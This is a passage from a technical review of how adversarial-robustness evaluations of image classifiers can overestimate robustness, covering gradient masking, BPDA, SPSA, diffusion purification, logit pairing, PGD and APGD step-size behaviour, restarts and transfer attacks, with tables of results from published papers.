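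Xie and colleagues had attacked their own resizing defence using a fixed set of 21 combinations of size and padding, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over more combinations as "computationally impossible". According to Athalye and colleagues, the original attack had overfitted to the fixed set, and EOT reduced accuracy to 0%. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) achieved nearly the same result without averaging at each step. They drew one new size and padding per step, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1% at a budget of 2/255. The averaging can therefore happen across successive steps, as long as the draws keep changing.

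Averaging can also help against a defence with no randomness. In the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues, each layer keeps only its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which activations survive, so the loss surface is full of small jumps and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, which smooths out the jumps. The table gives the robust accuracy they measured on 100 pictures for this network, for random input transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues, and for a JPEG defence by Das and colleagues.

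| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |

The first three attacks on the JPEG defence computed adversarial examples on the network without compression, then applied them to the network with it. The repaired attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and a loss that favoured confident misclassifications.

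Besides averaging, Pintor and colleagues made two other changes to the attacks on the first two defences. They increased the number of steps and corrected a fault in the original code, which returned the last picture it had tried even if an earlier one had fooled the network. The fault had hidden a success for 23 of the 100 pictures on the k-winners-take-all network and for 33 on the input transformations. The second figure is about as large as the robust accuracy originally measured for that defence, so much of its apparent robustness may have come from the fault, although some of the hidden successes may have been due to chance. On the k-winners-take-all network, the repaired attack had still not converged for some pictures, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

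### Masking that nobody designed

The defended Inception v3 network has no step functions, random choices or long loops. However, its developers trained it on single-step adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues show how such training can teach a network to produce misleading gradients. The training procedure takes one gradient step from a clean picture and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the result correctly. The training loss is low if the network has no adversarial examples within the budget, but it is also low if the loss surface curves so sharply around each clean picture that a single step doesn't produce an adversarial example.

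Several measurements indicate that the Inception network was of the second kind. Tramèr and colleagues found that a single-step attack reached, on average, 19% of the loss reached by an iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the defended one. The directions of the two attacks were also less similar on the defended network, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. The average gradient was larger on the defended network (0.17 against 0.10), so the surface around the clean pictures was not flat, but the gradient pointed the wrong way.

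This suggested an attack that moves away from the clean picture before it computes a gradient. It shifts every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then uses the other half on one gradient step. It caused more than twice as much error as the plain single-step attack, a variant of FGSM that aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This is also the attack that beat two gradient steps in the comparison described earlier. The two-step attack used half its budget on each step, so the two attacks differed only in their first half, where a random direction was more useful than the network's gradient.

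Transfer from an undefended network also avoids the misleading gradient, because the attacker computes the direction on that network instead. This is why images transferred from Inception v4 fooled the defended network more often than the white-box single-step attack did. On a second defended network, an Inception ResNet v2, the plain attack caused 21.4% error, transfer from Inception v4 caused 31.0%, and the attack with the random start caused 37.5%. Two gradient steps caused more error on this network than any of these, at 41.6%, so the masking was evidently weaker. Examples computed on the defended Inception v3 were also unusually weak against other networks. They caused 31.1% error on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary Inception v3.

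Adding the random start to the training attack alone did not fix the problem. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. (They note that Wong and colleagues later made a similar method work by tuning its step sizes.) Their own solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network can't influence. On Inception v3, this lowered the highest error that their transfer attacks caused from 40.8% to about 34%, and an attack with two gradient steps was again stronger than one with a random start. Later transfer attacks by Wu and colleagues caused at least 78% error on all of these networks, so better gradients had made the networks easier to evaluate but not very robust.

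### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also estimate a direction from the model's outputs alone. Uesato and colleagues did this with SPSA. It draws a random pattern v of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and measures the loss at x + δv and x − δv. The difference shows how the loss changes along v. Averaging the estimates from many patterns gives an approximate gradient. The attack then takes a step and projects the result back into the budget, as PGD does. Because δ is not infinitesimally small, the method can measure a change across a step function whose derivative is zero.

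Researchers attacked two defences with SPSA and with adversarial examples transferred from a gradient attack on the undefended network. With JPEG compression on ImageNet, accuracy was 15% under the transferred attack and 0% under SPSA. With PixelDefend, it was 75% and 10%. The transferred attacks therefore missed many adversarial examples, but these results don't show that SPSA beats a gradient attack on the complete defence. BPDA reduced accuracy on PixelDefend to 9%, about the same as SPSA, though on a different implementation.

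Sometimes the whole defence is differentiable, but the original evaluation left part of it out when computing the attack. A denoising network by Liao and colleagues, which won a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, had 75% accuracy under an attack computed without the denoiser. Accuracy fell to 0% when Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

When a model's gradients are useful, gradient-free attacks normally do slightly worse than gradient-based ones. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap on another adversarially trained network, 64.9% against 61.1%. SPSA ran there for 40 iterations with batches of 8,192, or more than 300,000 model evaluations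 per image. Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient. So when a gradient-free attack clearly does better, that is good evidence of gradient masking.

### A differentiable front end

One of the most extreme published cases uses only standard, differentiable parts. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. The front end had a skip connection, a path that carries the input straight to the output and normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on PGD examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very small learning rate.

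On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this front end had 91% accuracy on clean images and 88% after 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack lowered accuracy only to 75%, even though they included FAB, which its developers had presented as resistant to gradient masking. Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, lowered it to 1%.

The front end barely changes a picture, so Boytsov and colleagues ignored it when computing the gradient and used the gradient of the classifier alone. This attack, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), reduced accuracy to 0% with only ten steps and five restarts. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with a front end had 68% accuracy under standard PGD and 0% under BPDA.

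They then tested groups of three such models, in which a randomly chosen model answers each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with margins of error up to six percentage points. Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient from changes in the model's outputs.

| ResNet-18 models | Clean | PGD | Zero-order PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, no front end | 91% | 0% | 3% | 1% | not run |
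| One, with front end | 91% | 88% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three, no front ends | 92% | 2% | 66% | 76% | not run |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 64% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but hardly affects the gradient-free attacks. Random choice stops the gradient-free attacks but hardly affects PGD, probably because gradient-free attacks compare outputs that may come from different models. Together they stop both kinds of attack, although the models have almost no robustness. In the most misleading case, where the classifiers were also adversarially trained, accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack combined, but 18.2% on adversarial examples computed without the front ends.

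To look for a numerical cause, Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients during PGD on a larger network. They found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the entries were close to zero. The gradients had more extreme values than those of an ordinary network. The masking therefore does not look like a simple case of vanishing gradients. Training may have had the same effect as it did on the Inception network, though the experiments do not settle this. The front end could lower its training loss by making the PGD examples weaker, and with so little training this may have been easier than becoming robust.

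They found only one earlier case of a fully differentiable convolutional network becoming more resistant to PGD through training alone. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues observed the effect in MNIST networks trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about its training data. The effect was much smaller in those networks and appeared only where accuracy was already low.

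### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification works like PixelDefend but uses a more powerful generative model. It adds random noise to a picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model over many steps, and passes the result to a classifier. Because this process is long and random, an attacker needs correct gradients through all of it and enough random draws.

According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most evaluations of diffusion-based purification treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack, partly because it avoids differentiating through the denoising steps. But BPDA replaces the purifier g with the identity when computing gradients, and this approximation depends on g(x) ≈ x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on clean images and finds that blurring and JPEG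 compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make much larger structured changes. BPDA is therefore much less effective against diffusion purifiers, and its failure against one is weak evidence of robustness.

Exact gradients are difficult to compute because the standard method stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can exceed the available memory. *ADBM* (2024) reviews attempts to solve this memory problem for DiffPure, a purification defence published in 2022. Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure, approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which later work found to be flawed. Lee and Kim's approximation was closer but still did not give the full gradient. Chen and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others. *ADBM* argues that even this evaluation was insufficient.

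AutoAttack has a version for randomised models that uses EOT, but Nie and colleagues found cases in which this version was less effective against purification than the standard one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites this result as a reason to use PGD with exact gradients and EOT instead.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove in *DiffBreak* that a gradient attack through the complete system effectively targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, so the diffusion model itself begins to produce adversarial pictures. This challenges the argument of the defence's supporters that the diffusion model moves an adversarial picture back towards natural ones. The paper attributes the defence's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and poor test protocols.

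In the abstract of *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues criticise a protocol that purifies each adversarial picture once and records the label. A real attacker may be able to submit the same picture again. If a picture fools the system in 10% of random draws, a single test usually counts it as a failure for the attacker, but 20 independent submissions have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence collapses once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submission.

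Whether one success in 20 should count depends on the threat model. If a system locks a user out after one failed attempt, the single test is closer to the real risk. In one test of stochastic activation pruning, Athalye and colleagues had counted an attack as successful only if the network erred in all ten runs. That rule favours the defence even more, yet accuracy still fell below 10%. A system could also purify each picture several times and take a majority vote, which would filter out rare errors. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a literature synthesis by an independent researcher, that the majority-vote versions collapsed too.

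### Training runs that mask by chance

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's output for a perturbed picture differs from its output for the clean one. A weight, β, sets the penalty's strength. Because the training uses an iterative attack, one might expect it to avoid the problem Tramèr and colleagues found.

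Li and colleagues report otherwise in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024). They describe a "probabilistic robustness overestimation", meaning that the problem appears in only some trained models. They compare TRADES with logit pairing, an earlier method that also pushed the outputs for clean and perturbed pictures together. Researchers abandoned logit pairing because of gradient masking and unreliable robustness. According to Talluri, the effect in TRADES depends on the batch size, the learning rate and β.

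Earlier evaluations of an established training method may not rule out gradient masking in a new network, though developers often rely on them to do so. Those evaluations covered particular networks, and a new run with a different batch size may produce a network with misleading gradients even when the code, architecture and training attack are the same.

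## Local maxima, step size and number of steps

Even an exact gradient describes the loss surface at only one point. A search that keeps moving uphill stops at the first peak it reaches. This may be a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but lower than at another peak in the allowed region, and the network may err only at the higher peak. Whether PGD gets past the local maximum depends on the step size, the number of steps and the starting point, and evaluators often leave all three at their default values.

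### A one-dimensional example

A formula makes the earlier made-up example of a single pixel exact. Let δ be the change to the pixel, anywhere from −1 to 1, and suppose that the loss is

L(δ) = 0.6δ + 0.3 sin(10δ)

and that the attack succeeds wherever L is at least 0.42. The first term rises steadily and the second adds waves. Starting from the unchanged pixel at δ = 0, the loss climbs to a peak of 0.400 at δ = 0.177, drops to −0.023 at δ = 0.451, and climbs again to its true maximum of 0.777 at δ = 0.806. By the edge of the budget, at δ = 1, it has fallen back to 0.437. The first peak is therefore slightly too low for the attack, and the edge is slightly higher than it needs to be.

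| Attack | Path of δ | Highest loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0, 1 | 0.437 | succeeds |
| PGD from 0, step 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, … | 0.393 | fails |
| PGD from 0, step 0.01 | climbs to 0.18, then alternates with 0.17 | 0.400 | fails |
| PGD from 0, step 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, … | 0.437 | succeeds at every second step |
| PGD from a random start, step 0.1 | depends on the start | above 0.7 if the start is above 0.451 | succeeds in about 27% of runs |

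As in the earlier version, FGSM jumps over the first peak and PGD with small steps gets stuck on it. With a step of 0.1, PGD crosses the peak on its second step. The slope there has the opposite sign, so PGD steps back, and it then repeats these two moves forever. A smaller step only brings it closer to the top of the same peak.

A larger step size does help. At 0.5, PGD reaches the edge on its second step. It leaves on the third and keeps alternating, so a program that returns the last point instead of the best one would report success after 100 steps and failure after 101.

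The other remedy is to start PGD at a random point. With the same step of 0.1, it succeeds from any start above 0.451, and such starts make up about 27% of the range. Five independent random starts have about an 80% chance of finding the error, and ten have about a 96% chance.

FGSM succeeded by luck, because the slope at 0 contains no information about the loss at 1, which happened to lie just above the threshold. If the formula had 11 in place of 10 inside the sine, the loss at 1 would be 0.300 and FGSM would fail too, while PGD would still succeed from about 29% of random starts. Well-tuned PGD does better than FGSM on both surfaces. The percentages do not carry over to real images, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which give a search many more ways around a dip and also many more peaks to get stuck on.

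### Ten steps of a tenth

An attack can also run out of steps before it reaches any peak. This happened in the evaluation of an ensemble defence that Pang and colleagues proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). They trained several networks to classify pictures together, with an extra training term that rewarded differences between them. As *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes it, this diversity should make it harder for an attack to find small adversarial changes.

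Pang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of size ε/10. A pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of its range only if all ten steps go the same way. If two go the other way, it ends at 0.6ε, so the attack had almost no room to correct wrong steps. In the same tests, they gave Carlini and Wagner's attack 1,000 iterations.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the ten-step attack on 100 test pictures and measured 48% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell to 0% when they used 100 steps, and also when they used APGD with either loss. They propose an automatic check for unfinished runs, which flags a run if at least 1% of its total progress came in the last ten steps. The check flagged the runs on all 100 pictures. But in a ten-step run the last ten steps are the whole run, so any progress triggers the check. The fall from 48% to 0% is stronger evidence that ten steps were too few.

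Croce and Hein found the same weakness in two versions of this defence, one with adversarial training and one without. AutoAttack left about 1% robust accuracy on one and 0% on the other, where the original paper had reported 34.0% and 30.4%. On the version that fell to 0%, PGD with the original step size of ε/10 left only 0.36% when run for 100 steps with five restarts. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 88.55%. This network's gradients evidently pointed in useful directions, and the original attack had stopped too soon.

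### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, the method that Li and colleagues compared with TRADES, shows a harder case, in which the defence changes the loss surface so that an attack needs more steps and more starting points than usual. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the training loss:

L(x, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x + δ*) )

Here δ* is the change that the training attack finds, z gives the network's logits, D measures the distance between the two sets of logits, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted white-box PGD attack with ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

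Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the model its developers had released. The developers' evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. It reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of the pictures. An untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

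They also plotted the loss around individual pictures. The surface was sometimes bumpier on the defended network than on an undefended one, with a lower loss close to the original picture. PGD generally needed more steps on the defended network, but at the full budget both networks had an accuracy of about 0%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore compares results from different networks.

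Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, varied the attack's settings systematically in a broader study. They included two methods from the same proposal that need less computation. Clean logit pairing pushes the logits of different unaltered pictures together, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The developers had released no models for these two methods, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own.

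The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits with a budget of ε = 0.3. The default PGD takes 40 steps of ε/30. The tuned version takes 200 steps of about two thirds of ε, and the last column adds 10,000 random restarts. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates a direction from the model's outputs.

| Training method | Clean | SPSA | PGD, default | PGD, tuned | PGD, tuned, 10,000 restarts |
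|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half adversarial training | 99.1% | 92.7% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Half adversarial training plus logit pairing | 98.3% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

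On the network with logit squeezing, SPSA beat default PGD by more than 16 percentage points, but tuned PGD beat SPSA by 15 points, so the gradients were still useful. Tuned PGD used a single start and 200 gradient calculations per picture, whereas SPSA used more than 1.6 million evaluations of the loss (batches of 8,192 for 200 iterations). Default PGD may have done worse partly because it could not move pixels far enough. Its forty steps of ε/30 cover at most 1.33ε, while a pixel that starts near one edge of its range may need to travel almost 2ε to reach the other.

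Mosbach and colleagues regard the distorted surface as a form of gradient masking. It is milder than zero or random gradients, since an attack that followed these gradients with larger steps from enough starting points fooled the network on nearly every image.

Some images, though, needed a very large number of restarts. Plots of the final loss of all 10,000 restarts for individual digits show that, for certain digits, only a small share of restarts exceeded −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Above that value the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so with ten classes some other class must be more likely. The full search took up to 2 million gradient calculations per digit, 50,000 times as many as the default attack.

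Adversarial logit pairing retained more accuracy under attack in these experiments. On MNIST, its accuracy after all restarts was 88.9%, about the same as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a large perturbation budget of 16/255, its accuracy was 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for half adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this small advantage was real robustness or a distortion that their attack had not overcome.

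The released model for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, was much weaker than it first looked. Its accuracy was 31.8% under ten steps of PGD, 10.0% under 400 larger steps and 3.6% with 100 restarts. Combining logit pairing with full adversarial training gave 16.5% on this data, compared with 16.3% for adversarial training alone. The method's value thus varied by data set and training recipe, so the failure of one released model was not enough to judge it.

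Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. How close a single PGD run comes to that limit depends on the network. After the tuned run, 10,000 restarts lowered accuracy by another 5 percentage points on the half adversarially trained network and by 34 on the one with logit squeezing.

### What restarts and target classes cost

Suppose that one run from a random start breaks a given picture with probability p. Then r independent runs break it with probability

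1 − (1 − p)^r

At p = 27%, as in the one-dimensional example, ten runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1% the attack needs about 300 runs, and at 0.1% about 3,000. Evaluators rarely know p, and it differs from picture to picture. Each restart takes as much computation per picture as the first run, but the attack can skip pictures it has already broken, so most of the computation goes into the pictures that are hardest to break. If the total computation is fixed, more restarts mean shorter runs, which may end before they reach a peak.

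An attack can also vary the wrong class it targets instead of its starting point. Each target class gives a different loss surface with different peaks, so an attack that gets stuck when targeting "cat" may succeed when targeting "dog". *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes MT-PGD, an attack that targets the wrong classes in turn. Covering all of them takes 9 runs per picture on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. At 100 steps per run, an ImageNet picture would need 99,900 gradient calculations.

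Croce and Hein limit the computation their targeted DLR attack needs by targeting only the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original picture. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the targeted attack left 27.7% robust accuracy, compared with 32.0% for the untargeted version, but the targeted attack again had more runs (nine compared with five).

Random starts can be wasteful because two different patterns of noise may leave the network's outputs almost the same. Output Diversified Sampling draws a random weight for each class and moves the picture to raise the weighted sum of the logits, so that the main attack starts from points where the network's outputs differ. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* notes that both this method and MT-PGD rely on several restarts. The attack in that paper is instead meant to produce variety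 within a single run by using the conjugate gradient, which combines the current gradient with earlier directions.

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) attack the target network but use a second network, a surrogate with reliable gradients, to guide each step. They report that the attack needs no restarts and no search for a good step size, though it does need a suitable surrogate. They focused on networks trained with softened labels, which assign less than full confidence to the correct class. In one experiment they trained ResNet-18 networks on single-step adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. As they softened the labels further, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 0% to about 75%, which they attribute to gradient masking near the training images.

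### How APGD chooses its step size

APGD is designed to remove the need for tuning, so the evaluator sets only the number of iterations. The attack starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other, and shortens the step when progress slows.

Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step z and then mixes in part of the previous move, a technique called momentum:

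x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.75 (z − x⁽ᵗ⁾) + 0.25 (x⁽ᵗ⁾ − x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) )

The algorithm reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these fall after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so it explores for a long time at first and makes decisions more often later. At a checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
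- The best loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the algorithm did not halve the step size there.

After halving, the search returns to the best point it has found and continues from there.

In the one-dimensional example, APGD from δ = 0 would jump to the edge on its first move, as FGSM does, and so succeed at once. Only points on the highest peak have a loss above 0.437, so the best point would stay on that peak. Shorter steps would later climb towards 0.777. The long early steps are essential here. PGD's alternation between 0.1 and 0.2 raises the loss on only half of its moves, which would trigger a halving of the step size, but shorter steps alone would only bring it closer to the top of the wrong peak.

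Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD using the same momentum, on networks by Mądry and colleagues and networks trained with TRADES, for MNIST and CIFAR-10. PGD ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. APGD ran with six budgets, from 25 to 1,000 iterations. On 1,000 test images, APGD reached a higher average loss than PGD at every budget. It also gave lower robust accuracy, "always" according to the main text but "almost always" according to the graph's caption. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

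Across 43 defended networks, APGD's average advantage over PGD was modest. With cross-entropy, the best single PGD setting (momentum with a step of ε/4) left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for APGD. The figures were 50.42% and 49.46% with the margin loss, and 50.47% and 48.53% with DLR. APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 37 networks with the margin loss and on 35 with DLR.

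A poor step size can weaken an attack much more on a particular network than it does on average. The next table gives robust accuracy under plain PGD with cross-entropy on four CIFAR-10 networks from this comparison. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts.

| Defence | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
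| Ensemble diversity, the less vulnerable version | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |
| Zhang and Wang (2019) | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |

The step of 2ε was the worst choice on the first two networks and the best on the other two. With steps that large, PGD barely increases the loss, because each step moves every pixel to one edge of its range or the other. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search. They suspect that it works best where a defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps. Most of the cases where APGD was the weaker attack also come from the last two networks, because APGD uses its longest steps only early in the run.

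### Cycles and a conflicting result

The alternation in the one-dimensional example also occurs on real networks. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, studied PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum. Each move depends only on the current picture, so if the search returns to an earlier picture, it will repeat the same loop of moves forever.

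PGD can return to an earlier position more easily than it may seem. If it starts from the original picture and takes steps of ε/4, the change to each pixel can take only nine values between −ε and ε, apart from clipping at black and white. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the budget, opposite a point on the budget's boundary between two of these positions. The gradient at both positions points towards the adversarial example, so PGD steps past the point, the projection returns it to the boundary on the other side, and the next step brings it back to the first position.

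On a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, one run began alternating between two pictures after 845 iterations, and another began cycling through four after 934. In a two-picture loop on this network, the cosine similarity between successive step directions settled at about 0.7, so about 15% of the pixel values changed direction at every step, while the others were repeatedly pushed against a limit.

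Doldo and colleagues save computation by stopping a run when it finds an adversarial example or cycles back to an earlier image. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as running to the end. With a limit of 1,000 iterations, it saved between 42% and 92% of the iterations on five ImageNet networks, but less than 2% on two of four CIFAR-100 networks, where cycles rarely formed in time.

When PGD succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps on each of the twelve networks tested, although a few images needed far more. Doubling the number of steps is a common test of convergence, but it changes nothing once a run is in a loop. A stable result therefore doesn't show that the attack found the global maximum.

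They also compared this version of PGD with APGD and reached a different conclusion from Croce and Hein. Both attacks used cross-entropy, a budget of 8/255 and a total of up to 500 iterations per picture. APGD divided its iterations among five random starts. PGD used a fixed step of ε/4 and either stopped at the first loop or continued from a new random start. The networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, and the table uses RobustBench's labels for networks that have no common name.

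| Network | APGD | PGD, stops at a loop | PGD, restarts after a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
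| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |

PGD was stronger than APGD on five of the seven networks. On three networks the two attacks were within about 1.2 points of each other, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that APGD has only a small average advantage over a good fixed step. On the other four, APGD was between 7 and 11 points worse, which conflicts with that finding.

Doldo and colleagues argue that the original comparison was unfair to PGD, because its runs could waste iterations in loops that could have been used on new starting points. The objection is reasonable, but the effect seems to be small. In their own experiments, restarting after a loop improved PGD by at most 0.34 points and made it very slightly worse on two networks, so it cannot explain a gap of 7 points or more.

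Both papers report results for the network by Carmon and colleagues, and these match closely for PGD but not for APGD. Using PGD with a step of ε/4 and 500 iterations in total, Croce and Hein measured 61.86%, close to the 61.92% and 62.02% in the table. Using APGD with five restarts, they measured 61.47%, nearly 8 points below the newer figure of 69.35%. Even a single APGD run of 100 iterations gave them 61.74%.

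Pintor and colleagues provide a third measurement of APGD with cross-entropy on a network by Carmon and colleagues, also from RobustBench. They found 59% robust accuracy, but they used only 100 pictures. The uncertainty is therefore close to ten points either way, and the result favours the older figure only weakly.

A difference in settings, software version or input scaling could have weakened APGD in the newer experiments, even though Doldo and colleagues used the AutoAttack implementation. This is a guess, and the four large gaps may not all have the same cause. Until someone reruns both attacks on these networks with the same code, the four results are poor evidence that an adaptive step size is worse than a fixed one. It is safer to conclude from the two papers that PGD with a sensible fixed step is often about as strong as APGD on adversarially trained networks, and that an evaluator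 who runs only one of them may miss a failure that the other would reveal.

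## When examples are optimised on one model and used on another

A transfer attack can fail even when its loss, gradient and search all work, because the attacker searches on the surrogate without using the target. A better optimiser finds an image with a higher loss on the surrogate, but whether that image also fools the target depends on how much the two networks have in common.

### Fitting the surrogate

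Suppose that an attacker can change a picture in two perpendicular directions. A change of a in the first direction affects both networks, because both have learned the same feature. A change of b in the second affects only the surrogate. The margins, which are positive when a network errs, are

surrogate: a + 3b − 1

target: a − 0.4

and the budget is a Euclidean length of 1, so a² + b² ≤ 1. The best attack on the surrogate spends most of the budget in the second direction, with a = 0.32 and b = 0.95. It gives a margin of 2.16 on the surrogate but −0.08 on the target, which still classifies the picture correctly. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the surrogate's margin is only 1.6, but the target's is 0.4 and the attack succeeds. An attacker who has only the surrogate can't tell which direction the networks share.

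Fitting an adversarial example too closely to one model is a form of overfitting. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares finding an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogate, which is the model the example is optimised on, corresponds to the training data, and transfer to another model corresponds to performance on new data.

Another problem with attacks that look for the smallest change is that they stop as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the picture. In the example above, this happens at a change of length 0.32, where a is only 0.1 and the target's margin is −0.3. Even two very similar networks have slightly different decision boundaries, so a picture just past one boundary may fall just short of the other. An attack that uses its whole budget can move the picture further past the surrogate's boundary, which allows for some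 of this difference.

### One step against many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that single-step examples transferred better than iterative ones. They used four ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. Each pixel value could change by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps. They compared single-step FGSM with a 20-step version of it and with an iterative attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows the results for examples computed on one copy of Inception v3 and tried on the other.

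| Attack | Error on the source network | Transfer rate | Error on the second network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The transfer rate covers only images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. FGSM had the highest rate for all twelve pairs of different networks. The least-likely-class attack had the lowest, although it fooled the source network almost every time. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to a particular network's parameters, but did not test this.

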